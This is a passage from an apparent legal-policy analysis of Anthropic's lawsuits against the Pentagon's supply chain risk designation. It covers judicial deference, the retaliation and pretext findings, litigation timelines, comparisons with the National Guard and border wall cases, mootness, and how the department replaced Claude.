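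One ruling probably did not cause the whole change, since the later cases may have been weaker and Denbeaux had represented Guantánamo prisoners. Still, a fall from 59 percent to 8 percent is very large. The legal standard for detention had changed much less than the way judges treated the government's evidence. A plaintiff relying on a clear statutory limit on military AI could face the same problem, because the department would supply most of the evidence about what its systems had done.

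*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by Lee Epstein and three colleagues, examines six decades of civil rights and liberties cases. It found that the Supreme Court was less likely to support a claim of rights during wars and other crises, but only in cases unrelated to the war. This is evidence against the common belief that judges defer to the government whenever the country is at war. One possible explanation is that in war-related cases the justices pay more attention to whether Congress authorised the president's action. That would be encouraging for someone enforcing a statute, though the study covers only one court and ends in 2001.

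### The case for deference and the replies

The strongest reason to defer is that officials know more than judges about military risk, and soldiers suffer the consequences of a mistake. AI strengthens this argument in one respect, because even developers cannot fully predict how their models will behave. The D.C. Circuit majority quoted Anthropic's own descriptions of training Claude to follow "a set of normative principles" and giving it an "identity, character, values, and personality". An officer might reasonably not want such a system to face an unfamiliar moral problem in battle. At the argument in May, Judge Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg reported.

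Officials' expertise is a reason for judges to defer only if the officials have used it. According to Lin, the department misunderstood how Claude works, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department has kept buying such models from Anthropic's competitors. Their unpredictability is a much better reason to test all of them thoroughly than to exclude one company.

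The government also cites secrecy, since it may be unable to explain a danger without revealing sources or plans. Judges can partly solve this problem by reading classified evidence in private. The problem hardly arose in the California case because the whole record was public.

Democratic accountability is another argument for deference, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, concluding that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

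Accountability is a strong argument against letting a supplier direct military operations. It is a weaker defence of the exclusion, because the department could have avoided Anthropic's terms by buying a different model. Congress is also elected, so a judge who enforces a limit it wrote is upholding one elected body's decision against another's, and accountability alone does not favour the executive.

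### The case against deference and the replies

The most serious danger of deference is that officials will use national security to hide other motives. Just Security warns that automatic deference would become "a labeling trick", since the executive could protect almost any political punishment by calling it a security measure. Justice Clarence Thomas gave the usual reply in the census case, where he warned that opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith. If judges took up every accusation, they would spend their time investigating cabinet members' private thoughts. A sensible compromise is to require strong evidence of pretext from the government's own documents, which is roughly what the Supreme Court had in the census case.

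Just Security suggests that judges decide when to defer by asking whether the action was an operational judgment or a legal punishment, whether the security reason fits what the government did, and whether the record supports that reason. These questions easily separate a decision to stop using Claude from Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. They are less helpful on the FASCSA designation, which is the hardest case. The designation kept a product out of the department's own systems, which is operational, but it also barred the company's partners from using that product in defence work, which looks more like a sanction. Judges would still have to choose how much to trust the department there.

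Another objection is that deference can leave power without any real check. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Defenders of deference can fairly answer that the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case and ruled on every claim, and the America First Policy Institute itself agrees that national security cannot be "a phrase that ends judicial review". That is some reassurance, but a hearing offers little protection if the court accepts whatever the government submits.

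Critics also complain about thin records. The government answers that people making urgent decisions don't have time to write long reports, and that a short memorandum can be right. This would be convincing if a threat had appeared overnight, but the department had time to write down what it had considered. Anthropic's restrictions were about two years old, and the department planned to go on using Claude for months.

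### Retaliation and pretext in the two rulings

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government had seriously harmed the company, and that the speech was a cause of the harm. In California, the government argued that there was no protected speech, only a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this, citing *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials cannot suppress speech by putting pressure on a group's business relationships. The D.C. Circuit majority also accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, so the courts disagreed only about the cause.

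Lin found much of her evidence in what officials had written. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post, and the president called it a "radical left, woke company". Under Secretary Michael's memorandum, which was supposed to explain the security risk, was more restrained but in some ways more damaging to the government, because it listed the company's public statements as part of that risk. It said a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

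The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps without the speech. It argued that a silent refusal would have worried the department just as much. Lin was not persuaded. The same restrictions had been in force while the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and praised its product, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The government had also told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. If so, Lin reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms. This last point is clever but not decisive, because the department might reply that it stopped trusting the company because of the refusal.

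Lin also considered a test that gives the government more freedom when it deals with its own employees and contractors. She held that it did not apply because a boycott and a government-wide ban go far beyond what a dissatisfied customer does. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test.

Her finding of pretext rested mainly on timing. Hegseth ordered the designation on Friday, February 27. Michael finished the four-page memorandum on Monday, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The only earlier document the government offered was a vendor's report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed a homeland security secretary to reach a conclusion he had clearly favoured from the start, but that secretary had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

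The explanation also kept changing. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in future updates. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while White House officials discussed working with the company. The government could have argued that Mythos was for defensive cybersecurity and that a supplier may be safe for one job but not for another, but Lin noted that it offered no evidence to explain the difference.

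Judge Lin had to address one recent precedent that favoured the government. Earlier in 2026, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit had let an executive order against federal unions stand despite hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points. It found that the president would have issued the order anyway for security reasons. Lin distinguished that case because, in Anthropic's case, the orders themselves contained the hostile language.

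The D.C. Circuit majority interpreted the same months as a failed negotiation and found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and signed a large agreement with it. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the department kept negotiating. The department acted only after Amodei's final refusal on February 26.

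The majority said that insults like Hegseth's rarely help judges decide whether the executive acted lawfully. It thought his post was mainly about the contract, since he had demanded full access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. The Supreme Court treated the president's statements similarly in the travel ban case.

The majority's timeline is good evidence that the department would have kept working with Anthropic if the company had accepted its terms. It is weaker evidence of why the department punished the company instead of just dropping it. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the department used a rarely invoked statute rather than ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. A company could lose a contract for refusing a term and also receive a harsher penalty for complaining about it in public. The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the publicity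 led to the punishment, because Amodei's refusal on February 26 was itself a public statement.

The government's best answer to the memorandum is that it treated Anthropic's statements as evidence of what the company might do. Courts allow that in other settings. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove motive. A developer that announced it would sabotage a weapon would have little ground to object if the department believed it. But Anthropic had made no such threat, and criticising the department's policy is weak evidence that a company will secretly damage its own product. Lin's account of why the department chose such a severe measure fits the documents better than the government's.

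### Which disagreements were about deference

The two merits rulings disagree on many points, and not all of these disagreements result from how much each judge trusted the government. The table sorts the main ones by source.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an openly stated restriction create a supply chain risk? | No, under section 3252 | Yes, under FASCSA | The statutes |
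| Did Anthropic object to a military operation? | An executive asked about one, and Amodei told the department the company had no objection | A dispute over the operation left the department unsure that Claude would perform | The record |
| Might a future version of Claude let the department down? | The government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage | The department had "ample support" for its concern | The statutes and deference |
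| Was the matter too urgent for a hearing first? | No | Yes | Mostly deference |
| Did the secretary have to examine milder measures in detail? | Yes | No | Mostly deference |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the sanctions? | Yes, and the government had not shown it would have acted anyway | No, the refusal of a contract term did | The record, the legal test and the measures under review |

The statutory definitions affected the outcomes more than the language about national security suggests. Lin wrote that the government would lose under section 3252 "even according maximum deference", because the statute concerns covert sabotage and the record contained no sign of it. Under the majority's broader reading of FASCSA, the department needed very little deference to show a risk, since Claude had refused some government requests.

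Deference mattered more once the majority had found a risk. The statute still required the secretary to show that exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available, and the majority largely left those judgments about danger and practicality to Hegseth. A more demanding court could have accepted the same definition and still sent the decision back for a proper explanation of these points and of the urgency.

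The disagreement about the military operation is harder to excuse as deference. The majority wrote that "a dispute arose" over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the operation. Lin's record showed that an unnamed executive had asked another software company a question, but not whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use. Which description is right matters, because a company that objects to a mission during the fighting gives the department a much better reason for distrust than one that asks about it.

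The courts also used different tests for causation. Lin asked whether speech was a "substantial motivating factor" and then made the government prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When the evidence points both ways, as it did here, whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose. Besides a designation, Lin was reviewing the boycott and the government-wide ban, which are hard to explain as responses to a contract dispute. Her finding of retaliation was therefore less surprising than the same finding would have been in the D.C. Circuit.

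Henderson did not have to decide about retaliation, because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the May argument she had called it "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also focuses on the statute and objects that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The statutory argument is probably Anthropic's best ground on rehearing. After *Loper Bright*, the judges owe the department no deference on what "manipulate" means, and they could rule for the company without contradicting a military judgment.

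Morse's prediction of a rehearing rests on three major cases in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. In August 2020 it did so twice, allowing a House committee to sue over a subpoena to former White House counsel Don McGahn and refusing to make a trial judge immediately drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser. The full court may well see Anthropic's case differently from the panel, because Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's judges and Republican presidents appointed all three on the panel.

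But neither of the 2020 cases required the judges to question a military assessment of danger. The cases suggest that the full court will correct a panel on a point of law, but they are weaker evidence that it will overrule the department on what is safe in combat. Anthropic also has an argument for a rehearing that does not depend on the court's politics. Full appeals courts rehear cases partly to keep their panels' rulings consistent, and the ruling on Anthropic's right to be heard is hard to reconcile with the one on Hesai's.

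## How long each route takes

Anthropic filed its two suits on March 9, 2026, and asked for a rehearing 218 days later, almost six weeks after the department's deadline for removing Claude had expired. Yet both courts had worked fast by ordinary standards. Day counts in the calendar below start from the filing date.

| Day | Date | In court | At the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | February 24 | | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
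| −10 | February 27 | | The president and Hegseth announce the exclusion; OpenAI reaches its deal |
| −5 | March 4 | | Anthropic receives both designation letters |
| 0 | March 9 | Anthropic files both suits | |
| 17 | March 26 | Lin grants the injunction | |
| 24 | April 2 | The injunction takes effect and the government appeals | |
| 30 | April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | |
| 71 | May 19 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument | |
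| 143 | July 30 | Lin hears argument on the final judgment | |
| 171 | August 27 | Lin gives final judgment | Hegseth's six-month limit on using Claude runs out |
| 177 | September 2 | | The 180-day removal deadline arrives |
| 200 | September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government | |
| 218 | October 13 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | |

Sources differ on two of these dates. Bot Mutiny, citing the D.C. Circuit's opinion, dates the order from the department's chief information officer to March 6, which would make the removal deadline September 2. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the order to March 5, which would make the deadline September 1. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse puts Lin's summer hearing on July 27, but Parloff (2026) followed it live on July 30 in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

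Lin's injunction came early enough to protect most of Anthropic's business. But it left the FASCSA designation in place, so the department could keep removing Claude while the D.C. Circuit considered the case. That court ruled 23 days after the removal deadline. If Anthropic had won there, it would have been trying to get back into systems that the department had almost finished moving to its competitors.

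### The government's clock

Officials needed far less time. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of the exclusion. That same Friday, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office also blocked access. The department went from an ultimatum to a removal order in at most ten days, before Anthropic had filed anything.

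Putting a new model into service takes longer than signing the contract for it. The table gives four examples from GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and from its classified networks.

| Model and network | Agreement or announcement | In use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil | July 2025 | December 9, 2025 | About five months |
| xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil | December 22, 2025 | By August 31, 2026 | About eight months |
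| OpenAI's ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | February 9, 2026 | By August 31, 2026 | Under seven months |
| OpenAI's models on classified networks | February 27, 2026 | Probably between June and September 2026 | Roughly three to six months |

The last row is the least certain. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. On September 10, Under Secretary Michael told reporters that the move away from Claude was about 90 percent complete and that work on Palantir's Maven system had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes an official who claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil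 could not yet run AI agents or work inside an email inbox.

None of these first arrivals came close to Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release. Later versions should arrive faster because the developer already has its security approvals.

Several months is enough time for a court to act. Anyone who objected to OpenAI's classified agreement on the day the company announced it had about three months before the models were widely in use, several times as long as Lin needed for her injunction. But once a model is installed, its users can give it a new purpose immediately. An analyst who has been using it to summarise intelligence reports can ask it to profile protesters the same day.

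Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. Using several is sensible military planning, since the best model changes every few months. It also means that if one developer's terms forbid a task, officials can give it to another developer's model long before a judge could rule.

### What saved time and what cost it

Anthropic got an injunction in 17 days partly because it filed its evidence, six sworn declarations and 27 exhibits, with its motion on March 9. Lin set the timetable in a 21-minute video conference the next day, and Anthropic took only three days to reply to the government's response. Neither side called witnesses or went through discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents and question its people and often takes many months.

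The final judgment also rested on the written record, which both sides agreed was enough. At the July hearing Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude since the exclusion. The government's lawyer wanted a week to prepare an answer. Anthropic's lawyer thought the question was relevant but, according to Parloff, hoped it would not delay the ruling. The answer could have helped Anthropic prove that the government's fear of sabotage was insincere, but the company preferred a quick judgment, which it got four weeks later.

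The D.C. Circuit began at a similar pace. Its *Order* (2026) of April 8 gave Anthropic 14 days to file its main brief, the government 14 days to answer and Anthropic seven days to reply. The judges heard the case 41 days after the order and took another 129 days to decide it.

Extra briefs account for much of that delay. Two days after the argument, the judges asked both sides for further submissions within a week, and the two sides jointly requested another week. On June 24, the court joined Anthropic's second petition to the first and scheduled three more briefs, the last due on August 3. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, Judge Henderson would have refused this extra round. The new petition gave the majority a fuller record and made it easier to avoid deciding whether the first had come too early. But the extra round took 40 days, and the removal deadline did not change.

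Splitting the dispute between courts caused another delay. The Ninth Circuit put the government's appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, but Lin refused to wait, as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported on April 24. If she had waited, Anthropic could not have had a final judgment before September 25. Waiting could have spared the courts some duplicated work, because the cases overlapped. But a company that must win in both courts can resume government work only after the slower one has ruled.

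Secrecy caused little delay in California, where the record was public. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer said that the question an Anthropic executive had asked about a military operation was unsuitable for the public record. Lin could decide the case without knowing exactly what the executive had asked. In a suit over how the military had used a model, details of that kind would be the main evidence. The plaintiff's lawyers might need security clearances to see any of it, and the case could still be dismissed over state secrets, as Wikimedia's was after six years.

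### Troops in Los Angeles and Chicago

Anthropic was not trying to stop a military activity. The best recent comparison for a lawsuit that does is the litigation over President Trump's use of troops in American cities in 2025. State governments argued that he had exceeded his authority under the statute that lets a president take control of the National Guard, which governors normally command. California also relied on the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce civilian law.

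| Step | *Newsom v. Trump* (Los Angeles) | *Trump v. Illinois* (Chicago) |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | June 7, 2025 | October 4, 2025 |
| State sues (day 0) | June 9 | October 6 |
| First order against the government | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Appeals court's response | Suspends the order within hours, and on day 10 for the length of the appeal | On day 10, refuses to let the deployment go ahead |
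| Next major ruling | Day 85: after a trial, the judge finds a breach of the Posse Comitatus Act | Day 78: the Supreme Court leaves the block in place |

Both states had an order within three days, but the results were very different. In Los Angeles, the Ninth Circuit let the deployment of about 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines continue. The president had called up the Guard for 60 days, and that period ended before the trial opened on August 11. The department had extended the mission, but only about 300 troops remained. Judge Charles Breyer ruled for California on September 2, and the Ninth Circuit suspended that ruling two days later. On December 10 Breyer ordered the rest of the deployment to end, and the last troops left the city that month.

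In Chicago, a few troops had started guarding an immigration building when Judge April Perry blocked the deployment. The appeals court let the president keep the Guard under federal control but not deploy it. The Supreme Court took more than two months to decide the government's emergency application, partly because it asked for extra briefs on the meaning of "regular forces". This time the delay hurt the government, because the block on deployment stayed in force. On December 31 the president announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

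An early order is therefore much more useful if it survives the first appeal, and both appeals courts had ruled on that by day 10. Suing before the deployment was properly under way probably helped Illinois, because an order to wait disrupts less than an order to withdraw. But different judges heard the appeals, and the evidence of unrest was stronger in Los Angeles, so the comparison is imperfect.

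Oregon's suit shows that even a full trial can be quick. The state sued on September 28 over a deployment to Portland, and Judge Karin Immergut issued a first order on October 4. She held a three-day trial at the end of the month and granted a permanent injunction on November 7, 40 days after the state sued.

These cases are encouraging for anyone who wants a court to enforce a statutory limit on military AI. Judges dealt with the president's claims of urgency within days and questioned officials under oath within weeks. But the states had advantages that a plaintiff in an AI case would usually lack. The president announced the deployments, reporters filmed the soldiers, and each state had a clear injury of its own.

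### Ordinary cases

Most lawsuits are much slower. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes median times for whole cases, but not for preliminary injunctions. In recent years the median civil case in federal district court has taken somewhat under a year, counting the many cases that settle or that judges dismiss early. Civil cases that go to trial take around three years. The median appeal takes roughly nine or ten months, so the D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's case about three months faster than usual, even with the extra briefs.

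Contract claims start slowly. After the contracting officer's 60 days, the government has another 60 to answer a complaint in the Court of Federal Claims, so its first response in court could come on day 120. By then, Lin's injunction had been in force for more than three months. The boards of contract appeals have faster procedures, with targets of 120 and 180 days, but only for small claims, generally of $100,000 or less. A disputed case in the Court of Federal Claims commonly takes well over a year before any appeal, and Bitmanagement's took eight and a half years including appeals.

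The delay is tolerable in a dispute about money, because a court can add interest, but interest does not help a developer that wants a forbidden use to stop.

### Which uses each route could catch

The table assumes a plaintiff who has standing and enough evidence, and who sues immediately.

| Route | Time to a useful order | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Days | A deployment that has not begun, or a programme that is still running | A single search or strike |
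| Preliminary injunction | Two to four weeks if the evidence is ready | The same, in cases that need a fuller record | An operation that ends within the month |
| Bid protest at GAO | An automatic pause within days, a decision within 100 | A new contract | New uses of a model the department already has |
| Expedited final judgment | About six months | A lasting policy or programme | Most individual operations |
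| FASCSA petition | About a month for a stay, six or seven for a ruling | An exclusion of a supplier | Every use of a model |
| Contract claim | Usually years | A past breach, with money | Any use while it is going on |

Courts can stop ongoing surveillance more easily than these times suggest. A judge cannot act during a four-second search, but a system that profiles Americans from bulk data has to run again whenever the data changes, and an injunction against the programme would cover every later run. If the department built the profiles once, over a weekend, and kept them, the plaintiff could only ask a judge to restrict how officials used them.

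An attack by an autonomous weapon is over in minutes, so a plaintiff would have to challenge the decision to field the weapon. The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 should leave time for that, unless the department waives them. Suppose the department waived the reviews and notified the defence committees on the last of the 30 days allowed, a committee published the notice that day, and someone with standing sued at once. At the speed of Anthropic's case, an injunction would come 47 days after the waiver and take effect on day 54. An air campaign could easily be over by then. A temporary restraining order might cut this to about 33 days, most of them spent waiting for the notice.

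Surveillance can stay secret for much longer than a lawsuit against it takes. The National Security Agency had been collecting phone records in bulk under secret court orders for seven years when the public learned of the programme in June 2013. Judge Leon first ruled against it six months later.

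## Deployment that cannot be undone, and what remedies remain

By the time a judge rules on a military use of AI, the use may have ended. The government can then argue that the case is moot, meaning that the court must dismiss it because no ruling could make a practical difference. Plaintiffs can often avoid dismissal, because a case can continue if a ruling would benefit them even partly. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities obtained recordings of the church's conversations with its lawyers while the church was appealing. The Supreme Court unanimously let the appeal continue, since a judge could still order officials to return or destroy their copies.

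A claim can survive after the plaintiff has lost most of what it wanted. Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit is not moot, because the FASCSA designation still keeps the company out of the department's supply chain. But even if the full court rehears the case and Anthropic wins, no judge will make the department put Claude back into the systems it has moved to other models.

### Mootness and its exceptions

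The government cannot usually end a case just by stopping the conduct, because it could start again once the judge had dismissed the suit. The Supreme Court applied this exception to mootness, called voluntary cessation, to a national security programme in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued in 2013 over his placement on the No Fly List. Three years later the government removed him without explanation. An official declared that the government would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Court unanimously held that this did not make the case moot, since the government had not ruled out listing him again if he did the same things in future.

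If the department suspended an AI profiling programme after someone sued, *Fikre* would make it hard for it to get the case dismissed with a vague promise not to resume the programme. Secrecy could still help the government. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote in a concurrence that officials need not always disclose classified information to prove that a case is moot.

The government tried a similar argument in California, pointing out that it had stopped the measures against Anthropic. Lin replied in the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government was still defending those measures and had refused to agree to an order against them. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist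 despite Lutnick comments*). With the administration divided, a judge would have little reason to treat one official's friendly remark as the end of the dispute.

Courts can also rule on conduct that has already ended if such conduct always ends too quickly for them to review in time and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a small veteran-owned company complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had wrongly passed over businesses like it. The Supreme Court decided the case even though other companies had already finished the work, because the contracts lasted less than two years and Kingdomware would probably bid for more. A developer that regularly competes for short AI contracts could make the same argument.

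A person harmed in a single operation usually could not get a court order to stop the military from using the system again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked unconscious lacked standing to seek an order against chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. He could still sue for damages. Relatives of someone killed in a strike that AI had helped to plan would face the same difficulty in seeking an order against the system. People in a database that analysts search every day would have a much better chance of establishing standing, provided they could prove they were in it.

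Even a plaintiff who wins early may have to pay their own lawyers. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers obtained a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended licences over unpaid court fines. The state then repealed the law, which made the case moot. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the drivers could not recover their lawyers' fees, because a preliminary injunction does not conclusively decide the merits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented.

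*Lackey* concerned a statute on suits against state officials, but the main law on fees in suits against the federal government also requires the plaintiff to be a "prevailing party". The department could therefore lose at the preliminary stage, withdraw its policy permanently and leave a civil liberties group to pay all its own legal fees. This matters little to Anthropic, which is too large to claim fees under the usual federal provision. Smaller plaintiffs can reduce the risk by asking the judge to combine the preliminary hearing with the trial, so that the first ruling is also the final one.

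### The border wall

The government completed much of President Trump's border wall project while judges were still considering whether it was legal. Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion, and after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress provided $1.375 billion in February 2019. The president declared a national emergency on February 15, and the administration began looking for billions more, mostly in the military budget. The environmental group Sierra Club and a coalition of border communities sued four days later.

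They first challenged the Defense Department's transfer of $2.5 billion into its counter-drug account to build about 130 miles of barrier. Section 8005 of that year's defence appropriations act allowed such transfers only for unforeseen military needs, and never for something Congress had refused to fund.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24, 2019 | Judge Haywood Gilliam in California grants a preliminary injunction against the first transfers |
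| June 28, 2019 | Gilliam makes the injunction permanent and extends it to the rest of the $2.5 billion |
| July 26, 2019 | The Supreme Court suspends the injunction |
| June 26, 2020 | The Ninth Circuit rules that the transfers were illegal |
| July 31, 2020 | The Supreme Court refuses, 5–4, to lift its stay |
| October 19, 2020 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the government's appeal |
| January 20, 2021 | President Biden orders a pause in construction |
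| July 2, 2021 | The Supreme Court sets aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and tells Gilliam to set aside his own |

The stay of July 2019 largely decided the outcome. Crews started building in Arizona the next month. By January 2021, contractors had put up about 458 miles of barrier with money from all sources, more than four-fifths of it replacing older barriers. The plaintiffs had won in both lower courts, but they did not keep a binding judgment that the transfers were illegal. In 2023 they settled for measures such as wildlife openings and environmental repairs, which left the wall in place.

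The government had a reasonable argument for the stay. Its authority to spend the money was due to expire on September 30, 2019, so an injunction could have ended the project even if the government eventually won the case. Justice Stephen Breyer proposed letting the department sign the contracts before that date but not start construction, which would have protected both sides for a while. A judge in an AI case could similarly let the department buy and test a system but not put it into service. When the majority kept the stay in place a year later, Breyer objected that the government had by then signed its contracts and no longer needed the stay.

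The only reason the majority gave in 2019 was that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue over section 8005, and it did not decide whether the transfers were legal. The department could similarly deploy an AI system in breach of a statutory limit while the courts spent two years deciding who had the right to sue.

Software is easier to remove than a wall. The department can switch off a model in a day if it is willing to do without it. Its replacement of Claude is the best evidence of how difficult it is to do without a model.

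### How the department replaced Claude

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". But Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

Part of the difficulty was the software around the model. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reports that Palantir's Maven system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. While defence technology companies were dropping Claude, the military kept using it through Maven in the Iran campaign. Capital Brief reports that the system provided real-time targeting and ranked targets in that campaign.

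The department narrowly missed its September deadline. About a week after it passed, Under Secretary Michael estimated that the work was 90 percent complete and said he expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent mentions no formal extension or exemption for the remaining systems. Michael's figure is rough, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes an internal memo that set a separate deadline of September 1 for Air Force Research Laboratory contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products.

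OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over at least part of the work, under agreements that allow any lawful use. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, so he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success.

The exclusion also disadvantaged the government. In June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the department, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that frontier AI could soon accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). OpenAI's February deal was not an immediate substitute because, according to OpenAI, the department had confirmed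 that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

On this evidence, dependence on a particular model was serious but lasted months rather than years. The change was easier because competing models were available and the department already had a procedure for testing new ones, since each new version of Claude had completely replaced the last. Smaller suppliers were also interested. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals and combatant commanders were calling AI start-ups. Civilian agencies that relied less on Claude moved faster, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. Contractors seem to have had more trouble. Trade associations told Lin that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts.

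Because the department moved Maven to other models, the government could not plausibly claim that every order to remove one company's model is impossible to carry out. The move is weaker evidence about an order to stop a use, because the department kept using AI in Maven and made the change by choice. If a judge banned AI from selecting targets, no other supplier's model could legally take over the task, and officers might have to return to slower methods that fewer of them still practised. But an order against one use could also be less disruptive than replacing a model. Analysts told to stop profiling Americans could keep using the same software for translation and maintenance.

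### Dependence as a source of leverage

Deployment lock-in can also help a developer. If commanders badly need a model, its maker can ask for stronger terms before renewing an agreement, without going to court. The government's behaviour suggests Anthropic had some leverage. Hegseth threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on the day Anthropic received the designation letters.

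Anthropic could not easily use that leverage. The president's February order warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out. Threatening to withdraw its model from a military operation would also have confirmed the department's main fear about supply chain risk, and would probably have lost the company some support among judges.

OpenAI did better in one respect, because it got surveillance limits without a lawsuit, though their wording is weak. According to Scientific American, it accepted the department's general terms and then hurriedly added the limits that Anthropic had advocated. The department agreed to them while it needed a replacement for Claude.

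This leverage will probably shrink as the department spreads its work over several models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We’ll do whatever you want". A developer can still refuse to supply its model, but its refusal will do less to change what the military does.

### Why Lin granted three final remedies

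Lin's final judgment concerned sanctions on a supplier, but her reasoning about remedies would also apply to a challenge to a military AI programme. She set aside the unlawful agency decision (vacatur), issued a permanent injunction and declared that the government had acted illegally. The government objected to all three remedies.

It first asked her to send the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive back to the department without setting them aside. Under this remedy, called remand without vacatur, the agency corrects its mistakes while its decision stays in force. Judges consider how serious the errors are and how much disruption vacatur would cause. The Ninth Circuit used it in 2012 in a dispute over a California power plant, where vacatur could have led to blackouts. The D.C. Circuit used it in Hesai's case after finding only procedural errors.

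Lin refused because the department had violated the substance of section 3252 and Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. The government also could not show that vacatur would be disruptive, since her preliminary injunction had already blocked both measures for five months without any identified harm. The preliminary injunction therefore helped Anthropic win a stronger final remedy. If a judge refused early relief, the department could point to months of reliance on the new arrangement and argue that setting it aside would cause chaos.

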